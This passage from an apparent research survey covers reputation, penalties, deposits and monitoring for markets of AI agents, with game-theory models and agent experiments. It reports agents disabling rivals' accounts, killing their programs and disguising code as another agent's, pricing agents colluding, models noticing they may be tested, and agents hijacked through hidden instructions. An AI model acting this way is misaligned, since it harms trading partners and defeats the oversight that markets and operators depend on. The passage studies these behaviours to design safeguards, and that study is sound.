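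A penalty can still help at the second stage, because it gives the principal a reason to choose subcontractors carefully. When an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, fining the principal won't deter the attacker, but it also gives the principal a reason to pay for better defences. At the third stage, the only remaining options are a deposit or a limit built into the protocol. Hu and colleagues say that agents are moving towards the later stages, but they don't estimate how many are already there.

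Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) for "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run, so that responsibility always traces back to an owner. These entities could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Hu and colleagues object that this restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable. That objection hardly matters for deterrence, provided the entity has enough money to lose.

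### Whether agents treat a copy's losses as their own

When agents make their own choices, it matters how they regard penalties that fall on their copies or successors. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested three current models in a simulated economy: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each instance of a model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits per round for upkeep, and was shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models chose between packages of work that gave different rewards to themselves and to another instance.

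Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other instance. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits equally whether they went to itself, its "continuation", a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals. It was often willing to be shut down if its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would, although the two descriptions differed only in that one word.

How well a penalty on its successor deters an agent may therefore depend on what the operator calls the successor. A fine on the agent itself also won't deter it if it counts its continuation's credits as its own and the continuation gains more from the cheating than the fine takes away. To deter such an agent, the penalty has to exceed the combined gain of all the copies.

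In another version, the models learned that future partners would see a record of their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became more generous, GLM mainly towards models less like itself. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it already valued other instances' credits as much as its own in nearly every condition. Despite the record, GPT-5.6 Sol was no less willing to let another instance be shut down for its own gain.

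These results count against the claim that language-model agents can't respond to reputational incentives. However, the models were responding to a sentence in a prompt, which is different from learning through punishment. Perrault and Wilder also warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter the models' behaviour. Some of the models may have adjusted their behaviour because they suspected they were being observed. GLM 5.3 mentioned a possible test or simulation in 19% of its responses in the basic version.

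### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Even a principal who cares only about money may find it worthwhile to build a reputation and then exploit it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. An agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine the volume of business the agent receives. In the numerical version, volume is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum.

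In each period the agent can work honestly or cheat once on a large scale:

- Honest work earns a fee on the volume, minus the cost of providing good quality. Better quality improves later ratings.
- Cheating takes a much larger share of the volume. The agent then pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the fee is 6% of the volume and a cheat can take 70%. The maximum volume is 1, a new identity starts with a volume of 0.01, and the reset cost is 0.05.

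The comparison is simplest when reputation changes so slowly that it is almost fixed. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest fees on a volume v are worth 0.06v/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6v. Cheating brings in 0.7v at once, minus about 0.045 to account for the reset cost and the small value of starting again. Cheating is therefore more profitable when v exceeds about 0.45, so the agents with the best reputations, who have the most business, cheat while the others stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the future fees are worth 1.2v and honesty is more profitable at every volume.

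A better reputation raises both the amount an agent can steal and the future income it would lose by cheating. In general, the amount it can steal grows faster, increasing the temptation to cheat, when the share a cheat can take exceeds f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee rate and δ is the discount factor.

Gatta and colleagues note that the discount factor rises as clients arrive more often, which should favour honesty among fast agents. But their model lets an agent steal only one period's volume, and slow detection can cancel the benefit of frequent business. If cheating goes unnoticed for two periods, the agent takes about 1.37v even at a discount factor of 0.95, and cheating becomes profitable again at volumes above about 0.22.

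Treating newcomers generously has a similar effect. If a new identity immediately received a quarter of the maximum volume, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat regardless of its reputation, and would keep cheating under each new identity. The business that a new identity doesn't get serves here as the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

A stake can remove the temptation, and reputation greatly reduces the stake required. Suppose locking up money costs 3% of the stake per period. An agent that ignored the future would need a stake of about 61% of the volume to stay honest at the maximum volume. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 8% is enough, because the agent also has future fees to lose.

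Stakes make honest business less profitable, so the agent invests less in quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, though, a larger stake never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as honest work remains profitable. Quality also falls as an agent's ratings rise, because there is less to gain from improving them further, but it rises with maturity.

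Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally narrowed the range of reputations at which an agent gains by cheating. Forcing a cheating agent to start again under a new identity usually deterred it better than lowering its score, because an agent that keeps its identity also keeps its long track record. The simple threshold closely matched the full solution when new information replaced 0.1% of the old reputation each period, and became less accurate as that share rose towards 20%.

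These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from a real market. The model leaves out fake reviews and assumes that a cheat's reputation suffers immediately.

### Testing the remedies

Reputation deters cheating best when the record is attached to the principal, who gains or loses money, but it predicts conduct best when the record is attached to the configuration that produced that conduct. The proposed remedies mostly help with deterrence or prediction, but not both.

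"Know Your Agent" schemes, named after the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks carry out, would link each agent to a verified person or company so that penalties can reach the principal. A related proposal would give each agent an identifier that shows who deployed it, its safety certificates and any past incidents. Such schemes need someone to check documents, a link that operators can't secretly transfer to others, and a court or marketplace that can collect from the principal.

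They exclude agents that have no principal, people who lack acceptable documents, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support forums for people with AIDS, who may not want anyone in their ordinary lives to know about their condition.

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Each person can obtain only one for a given market, and even the issuer doesn't know which identifier a person has.

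1. The person creates a new pseudonym and disguises it mathematically, which is like sealing it in an envelope lined with carbon paper.
2. She signs the request with her real identity and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that she has not had an identifier for this market before, and signs the envelope without opening it.
4. She removes the disguise. The issuer's signature has passed through to the pseudonym, which she can now show to others.

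The issuer could still guess who owns a pseudonym that appears just after a request, so users should wait a random time before using theirs. In a market for software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal and cover all copies of the agent, so that misconduct by one copy damages the record of all. A cheat could buy other people's identifiers, but would then have to pay for each new name. Whoever issues the identifiers decides who can trade, so the scheme needs protection against abuse by the issuer.

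Deposits work without anyone knowing who the principal is. A party with 1,000 names needs 1,000 deposits, which makes Sybil attacks expensive. But someone has to judge whether an agent has forfeited its deposit, so Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees. Fees, however, can exclude poorer users without deterring rich ones. In their example, players stay for ten periods on average, and rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. A fee has to be about 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player can earn only about 10 during its stay. A refundable deposit excludes fewer people, because an honest user loses only the use of the money until it is returned, but it still excludes those who can't raise the sum.

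Trust can be built slowly by starting new agents with small deals and gradually giving them larger ones. Nobody has to verify an identity or hold any money, but this approach excludes agents that exist for only one task and delays every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick find it less efficient than having newcomers pay dues to veterans, because nobody benefits from the business lost during the delay.

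Fast agents can also build up a record on thousands of tiny deals within hours and then cheat on a large one, which Hu and colleagues call "speed washing". A marketplace could judge a name by its age instead of its number of deals, but an operator could register 1,000 names today and wait. Requiring a deposit for each name throughout the waiting period would make this expensive. With the $75 stake from the previous section, 1,000 names would cost $3,750 a year in interest, while an honest operator with one name would pay $3.75.

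A record tied to a model version is meant to predict how that version will behave. The operator supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular configuration is running, ideally without revealing trade secrets. If the configuration changes, the record starts again. Identical copies could share one record, so 1,000 copies with 100 deals each would have a combined history of 100,000 deals.

If an agent must start a new record whenever it changes, the rules have to define what counts as a change. If every new memory counts, an agent that remembers its deals gets a new record after each one. If only a change of model counts, an operator can turn an honest agent into a cheat by rewriting its instructions while keeping its good record. Strict rules exclude agents that learn from experience and operators whose model suppliers update without notice. They also penalize operators for installing security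 fixes, since each fix erases the agent's record.

A marketplace could reduce these costs by keeping two records, one for the principal and one for the agent's configuration. After an update, the principal's history would carry over while the new version built up its own. Partners might trust a long-established principal with moderate sums immediately, but wait for evidence about the new version before risking more.

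## How AI agents respond to these mechanisms in experiments

The arguments for trust, reputation and sanctions mostly depend on agents responding to incentives as game theory predicts. Researchers can test this by giving AI agents a reason to cheat and then adding a mechanism that should make cooperation more rewarding than cheating.

### CoopEval: the same models under four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms using the same six language models and the same four games:

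- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the data swap with 1 added to each, so mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
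- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it and decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with 0.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

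In single games with no mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about a fifth of the public goods games.

Two of the mechanisms, repetition and reputation, rely on future dealings. Under repetition, a model kept the same partner, saw their last three rounds together, and had an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, it met a random new partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. An extended version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own previous rounds, and so on.

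The other two mechanisms can work in a single meeting. A mediator is a program that acts for any player that delegates its decision. In the data swap, a mediator could follow a published rule to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for an agent that delegates alone. If A delegates, B earns 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by refusing.

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose an agent that defects on a cooperating partner must pay that partner 1.5. The defector's payoff falls from 2 to 0.5, and the victim's rises from −1 to 0.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The contract works like a fine paid to the victim, with certain detection and guaranteed payment.

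The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and they then played under the winner.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores rise with cooperation, but they are not cooperation rates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
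|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, though those that rely on repeated play need a high enough chance of further rounds. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect such large differences.

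Impatience doesn't explain them either. With a fixed partner, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma but needs 0.625 in the trust game. The experiment used 0.8, which is high enough for both, yet repetition worked far better in the trust game, where cooperation requires more patience. The models seem to have had more trouble finding the cooperative strategy than valuing future payoffs.

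### Why changing partners did so badly

Replacing a fixed partner with a series of strangers cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.32, even though each stranger came with a record. The models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which leaves little reason to build a good record.

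In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that records are harder to use than contracts because a contract states the new incentives openly, while a record has to be interpreted. The models also had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. Under the leading eight social norms, defecting on a known cheat does not damage an agent's standing, but the models were not instructed to apply such a rule.

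The extended record contains the information this rule needs, so its lower average score is surprising, but most of the gap comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of record length and continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma, and the extended record did better in two and worse in three. This is weak evidence that more information about past partners does harm.

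The same tests compared records of different lengths. With two rounds of history, the scores were 0.49 for the partner's own record and 0.54 for the extended one. With three rounds they were 0.41 and 0.36, and with four, 0.42 and 0.41. Shorter records may be easier for models to read, but each figure comes from only three runs.

When the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, the score with the partner's own record fell from 0.54 to 0.41 and then 0.32. This directly contradicts the theory, which predicts that a longer expected future makes cooperation more attractive. The scores with the extended record and with repetition showed no clear trend.

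### What made contracts and mediators work

The models voted on the proposals, so one good design was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models produced a workable contract only 50–67% of the time. Mediators did worse on average, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly in their interest.

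A high average payoff can hide exploitation, because contracts can also move money between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

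They then simulated a market in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99 because the models that cooperated reliably with each other earned more. They could not run this simulation for reputation. The result is encouraging for systems where agents compete, but the simulated users could choose only among the six original models. In a real market, someone might also train agents to exploit the mechanism.

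### RepuNet: ratings, gossip and dropped links

Reputation did much better in Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their system, RepuNet, lets agents form opinions, spread them and choose partners. The main experiments used 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Some had instructions to care about the group and others to put themselves first. After each encounter:

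1. Each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also updates a description of its own reputation.
2. It decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future dealings.
3. If it feels strongly about how the partner behaved, it can tell another agent.
4. The listener updates its own opinion of the partner, and may drop the partner if the two have already met.

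Ren and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee promises to share its returns. They then removed parts of the system. The table shows how often agents cooperated over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
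| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own ratings. In a group of 20, an agent soon meets many of the others, so it depends less on news from third parties than an agent in a large market would. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was also positive, which helps agents find good partners but doesn't warn them about cheats.

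With the full system, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off agents with poor reputations. The ability to drop links probably contributed to this, but Ren and colleagues never removed it on its own, so its separate effect is unknown. None of the versions they compared included agents instructed to spread false gossip.

Several differences could explain why reputation worked in RepuNet but not in CoopEval. RepuNet's agents consulted a judgement they had already written down, while the CoopEval models had to interpret a list of past moves. RepuNet's agents could also avoid a bad partner, and some of them started out wanting to help the group. Testing the CoopEval models with a ready-made score and the right to refuse a partner would help separate these explanations.

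### Punishment among agents that learn from rewards

Unlike language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, the agents in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) started with no strategy and learned from rewards by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Groups of five played the prisoner's dilemma over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent in someone else's game (third-party punishment), or both. In some versions they could also choose their partners by reputation.

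Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but a punisher whose target was a defector also received a reward. When the reward was 7, an agent lost 3 points overall by punishing a defector. No group learned to punish, and cooperation collapsed in all of them, even where punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation and could attract partners. When the reward was 12, an agent gained 2 points overall by punishing a defector, and every combination of mechanisms produced mostly cooperative groups.

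People in laboratory experiments often punish cheaters at their own expense. These learning agents did so only when they gained from it, which supports offering bounties for enforcement. But the target lost only 3 points, so at least 9 of the bounty's 12 points would have to come from elsewhere, such as a marketplace's fees.

The combinations differed once punishment was profitable:

| What agents could do | Cooperation | Total reward for the group |
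|---|---|---|
| Punish their own partner | Lowest | Second highest |
| Punish their own partner and choose partners | Slightly higher | Highest |
| Punish third parties | Higher | Lower |
| Punish both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

Groups that used only direct punishment punished cooperators for a long early period, which discouraged cooperation. They eventually learned to punish only defectors, and punished less as defectors became rare. About a tenth of agents still defected, but the group wasted little on punishment. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated earlier and more, but never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities for such mistakes. Partner choice helped most alongside direct punishment, but slightly slowed how quickly agents learned to cooperate when they could punish third parties.

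Dasgupta and Musolesi also tested reputation and memory of past dealings without punishment or partner choice, and every agent ended up defecting. Cooperation also collapsed when agents could choose partners but punishment was unprofitable. One likely reason is that a chosen partner couldn't refuse, so even an agent with a terrible reputation could always find someone to cheat. A marketplace that relies on reputation should therefore let both sides decline a deal.

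In another test, defection spread through the group when agents deciding whether to punish saw the target's reputation as well as its latest action. This suggests that penalties work better when they are based on the specific act rather than the agent's general record. All these results assume that reputations are complete and honest, and that the simulation itself labels each punishment as deserved or not.

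### Larger groups, shared work and conflict

Agents can also fail when none of them gains from cheating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. They shared a forum and a code repository and submitted each change for merging into the common version.

As the groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steepest for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those models submitted 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and also merged most of their work. Naming one agent as chief executive or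 assigning roles in advance made little difference.

This experiment tests coordination rather than enforcement. It shows that larger groups can fail even when all their members are willing to cooperate, and a monitor could easily mistake such failures for defection. It doesn't show whether larger groups cheat more, because the agents had a common goal and faced no penalties.

Anthropic has also tested agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In the pricing game, agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When agents could not communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Closing private channels may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion.

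Reputation systems need agents that can tell which reports to believe. Anthropic tested this by having agents choose routes using information from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. It did not warn the agents that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

Agents may also use enforcement tools against each other. Anthropic gave three agents control of the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. Across the runs, many agents disabled the others' accounts or killed their programs, and some disguised their own code as another agent's. A system that punishes whichever agent appears responsible could then punish the agent that was imitated. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although it sometimes locked the others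 out first.

### The dispute over toy experiments

Experiments with simple dilemmas may be a poor guide to how deployed agents behave. Agents in these games are told every payoff and choose among a few actions, while a deployed agent has to work out from a long and messy task whether it is in a dilemma at all. Its principal will rarely tell it to care only about its own points. Models may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from their training data, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect may be one reason the models did best in that game. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less uniformly than identical copies in a laboratory.

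Simple games isolate causes. When agents behave well in a real marketplace, the reason could be its reputation system, the threat of legal action or the kind of agent it attracts. CoopEval held the models and games fixed and changed only the mechanism, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.80 with contracts must come from the contracts as implemented.

This reply justifies comparing results within an experiment, but not treating the numbers as a forecast. Even the ranking may not carry over, since Tewolde stresses that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism and that other versions could rank differently. The most transferable finding is probably that current models can fail to use a mechanism that makes cooperation rational, even when the rules are short and clear.

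### What the experiments leave out

The comparisons in CoopEval, RepuNet and the reinforcement-learning study did not vary four conditions that matter in fast markets.

In these experiments, agents take turns and slow decisions carry no penalty. An agent that makes 100 deals a second probably can't consult a large language model about each one, so it would have to leave most decisions to a simpler program. Anthropic observed something similar when agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents used their judgement to write programs, which then requested access 30 times a second without it. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

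CoopEval updated its records before each new round, so it did not test reporting delays. Sirur and Muller's simulations show how much a cheat can gain from slow reports, but their cheat followed a programmed strategy. Delaying CoopEval's records by a few rounds would test whether a language model discovers that it can gain in the same way.

**Replaceable identities.** In these experiments, no agent could abandon a bad record and return under a new name. Perrault and Wilder came closer to testing this by varying whether models believed another instance was their continuation or a copy. Tewolde describes a related experiment in which models cooperated more with partners they believed were similar to themselves. It made little difference whether the similarity score was meaningful or random, so a cheat might win cooperation by claiming to be a copy.

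The agents played for points, so no principal lost money. A principal who lost money might rewrite the agent's instructions, switch models or stop trading. The simulated market in CoopEval includes only switching models, and it assumes that users can see which model earns the most.

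## How much monitoring is needed, and whether a central party must do it

In the experiments of the previous section, agents received complete and accurate records without having to do any work to get them. In a real market, someone has to produce those records, and the work grows with the number of agents.

### How information has to grow with the market

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) relates cooperation to three quantities: the number of agents N, the discount factor δ, and the information K that monitoring yields per period. K measures how much the signals reduce uncertainty about what all the agents did. A signal with two possible values yields at most one bit, however many agents it covers.

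If agents never made mistakes, a one-bit alarm could be enough monitoring for a market of any size. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever at least one agent defects, and everyone then stops cooperating. Each agent knows that its own defection would set off the alarm. But if each of 1,000 agents defects by accident 1% of the time, the other 999 all cooperate in only about one period in 23,000. In all other periods the alarm sounds whether or not the remaining agent defects.

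With independent mistakes of this kind, the result has two parts:

- If (1 − δ)N/K grows without bound as the market grows, cooperation fails. On average, agents do almost exactly what they would do in a single meeting.
- If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, random auditing can sustain cooperation. In each period a monitor checks some agents at random and publishes what they did.

Ignoring interest, an agent expects to stay for 1/(1 − δ) periods. If the monitor checks M agents per period, an agent can expect M/[(1 − δ)N] audits during its stay. The first part of the result therefore means that agents won't cooperate if they are very unlikely ever to be audited.

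Suppose that agents deal once a second and stay for an hour on average. With 1,000 agents, ten audits a second give each agent an average of 36 audits per stay. With a million agents, the same rate reaches fewer than 4% of agents even once during their stay. Getting back to 36 audits per stay takes 10,000 audits a second, 1,000 times as many. Under the second part of the result, the increase must be about 2,000 times, because log(N) also doubles, from about 7 to about 14. Both parts describe what happens as markets grow very large, so they show how monitoring has to scale but not whether 36 audits are enough.

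Faster play can offset the growth of the market, but only if each period still yields as much information.

| Agents | Period | Audits per period | Audits per second | Audits per agent in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 10 | 10 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 10,000 | 10,000 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 seconds | 10 | 10,000 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 seconds | 0.01 | 10 | 0.036 |

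In the fourth row, agents act 1,000 times as often and the monitor works 1,000 times as fast. In the last row, the monitor can still do only ten audits a second, and the extra speed doesn't help. Auditing a log of 1,000 deals would help because it provides information about all of them at once.

In some markets, K grows with N automatically. When agents meet in pairs and each sees what its partner did, every additional agent adds an observer. K also grows with N on platforms such as eBay, which rate each seller separately. It doesn't grow when the only signal is a market price or a figure for total use, because that is a single number however many agents contribute to it.

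The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how many agents could gain by defecting. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe one seller who chooses high or low quality for many buyers. The buyers have no way to cheat, so checking the seller is enough. Similarly, if a million agents buy from one data service, monitoring the service may be enough.

Agents that are copies of one program may also need less monitoring, since they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. If copies in a group share their mistakes but each group's mistakes are independent of the others', the impossibility result weakens in proportion to the size of the groups. A million agents in groups of 1,000 copies might then need no more information than 1,000 separate agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how far their results hold when mistakes are not independent.

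### Why random audits are enough

A monitor could also divide all the agents into groups and report which groups had an unusual number of defections. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, compares this with random auditing. With a million agents and 100 bits per period, an agent's conduct would change its group's report roughly 1% of the time, while an audit would reach that agent only about 0.01% of the time.

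Random auditing nevertheless provides roughly the same incentives as group reports. After a bad group report, the market has to change how it treats thousands of agents at once, and a large change for each would sacrifice a lot of cooperation. After a bad audit, it can penalise one agent heavily while the others carry on. The two effects cancel out, so apart from the factor of log(N), no other way of using the same amount of information does substantially better.

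That factor comes from the need to protect every agent from bad luck. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's scheme, rewards and penalties build up over a long block of periods and take effect in the next block. If audits happen to hit one agent so often that its accumulated total exceeds what the next block can deliver, the scheme breaks down for everyone until the block ends. Blocks must therefore be long enough that this is unlikely to happen to any of the N agents. Similarly, seeing every name in an urn of 1,000 at least once takes about 690 draws of ten names each. With a million names and 10,000 per draw, it takes about 1,380 draws, although each draw still covers 1% of the names.

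Deposits don't remove the need for more audits either. If the market grew a thousandfold and the number of audits stayed the same, the penalty needed to deter a defection would also grow a thousandfold.

Punishing the whole group when too many agents appear to have defected is far less effective. If the cut-off is high enough that honest groups are rarely punished, a single defector almost never pushes the count past it. Suppose that agents slip 5% of the time and that defecting gains an agent a third of the range of its payoffs, as in the data swap. Even with the best cut-off, group punishment then requires relationships of at least about 60 periods among 1,000 agents. Among 10,000 agents it requires tens of trillions of periods, which is over a million years at one period a second.

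Large human groups also seem to rely on individual penalties. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales, and offenders risk searches, fines and the loss of their farms. Members appear to comply because of these penalties rather than out of fear that one cheat would start a price war.

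### Signals that protect privacy

Organisations will often want to keep their agents' dealings confidential. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show that strong privacy and cooperation can conflict. They use a standard from computer science called differential privacy, which limits how much one agent's conduct can affect what anyone observes. For any set of possible signals, changing one agent's action may raise the probability from P to at most

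e^ε × P + γ,

where small values of ε and γ mean strong privacy.

Suppose that payoffs in each period run from 0 to 1. In any period of any equilibrium, an agent can then give up at most

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

by cooperating instead of doing what pays best at once. The reasoning is short:

1. An agent forgoes an immediate gain only if taking it would make its future worse.
2. Its future depends on its conduct only through the signals that others observe.
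3. Privacy limits how far its conduct can change those signals, and so how much worse its future can become.

For example, many agents might share a computing service where overuse immediately gains an agent 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the service reveals the conduct of k agents chosen at random out of n, then ε is 0 and γ is k/n. Full restraint is possible only if 99 × k/n is at least 0.2, so the service must sample at least roughly one agent in 500. This means two or three agents out of a thousand, but about 2,000 out of a million. As in Sugaya and Wolitzky's result, the service has to check more agents as the market grows.

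Publishing the share of agents that overused the service, with a random error added, protects privacy better as the group grows, since each agent has a smaller effect on the share. If the error stays the same size, ε + γ falls almost in proportion to 1/n, and cooperation disappears in large groups. Further analysis of the published figure can't restore the incentives, because the results are at least as private as the figure itself. Publishing more statistics weakens privacy, but only gradually.

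The theorem also applies to harmful cooperation. Pai and colleagues show that collusion may be impossible in a large industry where firms observe only a noisy market price. To prevent its agents from fixing prices, a marketplace could therefore publish a noisy average price instead of individual offers.

The theorem doesn't cover many ordinary dealings. A buyer that receives worthless data learns what the seller did, and no privacy rule can prevent this without hiding the data itself. The buyer can respond even if the seller's conduct stays secret from the rest of the market. A monitor that keeps honest conduct confidential but exposes the agents it catches also isn't private in the theorem's sense, because an agent's conduct then has a large effect on what others see.

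### What a central observer adds

A market may have plenty of information but leave it scattered among agents that each know only their own dealings. To see what collecting it could achieve, Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a neutral mediator who sees every signal. The agents see none, and receive only private recommendations about what to do next. This arrangement can support every equilibrium outcome that the same signals support in any other hands:

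1. The mediator works out what each agent would have seen and done under the original arrangement.
2. It recommends that action to the agent.
3. The agent now knows less than it would have known before. If it had no profitable way to deviate with more information, it has none with less.

The mediator can often do better. When two agents see private signals with independent errors, cooperation can fail because neither has a reason to start punishing alone. A mediator that sees both signals can tell both agents to stop cooperating at the same time.

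This is a strong argument for collecting information centrally, but it assumes that the mediator is honest, costs nothing and sees the signals directly. A real monitor must often rely on reports from agents that may lie. Even an ideal mediator can't make up for missing information, because the impossibility result for large markets still applies. If fewer than 4% of agents ever face an audit, collecting the results centrally makes little difference.

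Public signals can do nearly as well as the mediator if four conditions hold:

- Each agent's conduct produces its own signal.
- The errors in different agents' signals are independent.
- A defection changes the signal enough for others to detect it, without relying on extremely rare signals.
- The agents are patient enough for the number of agents and the quality of the signals.

Under these conditions, doing without the mediator raises the information requirement by at most a factor of about log(N), or 14 for a million agents, times a constant that may be large. A public record with a separate entry for each agent meets the conditions fairly well. A central collector is more useful in a market where every organisation keeps its observations to itself, because the conditions don't hold there.

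Agents must also be unable to edit the record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who meet at random and can erase signals from their own records. Suppose one action is best in a single meeting whatever the other player does, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. If players stay in the market long enough, they almost always choose that action in every equilibrium.

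### The law merchant

A central party can sustain cooperation even if it watches nobody and has no power to punish. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model of the private judges who they believed had enforced commercial law at the medieval Champagne fairs in France. Merchants in the model rarely meet the same partner twice and can't keep track of everyone's history. The judge, known as the law merchant, can't seize goods or imprison anyone. Each deal goes as follows:

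1. Each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each behaves honestly or cheats.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can appeal to the judge, at a further cost, but only if he paid for a query before the deal.
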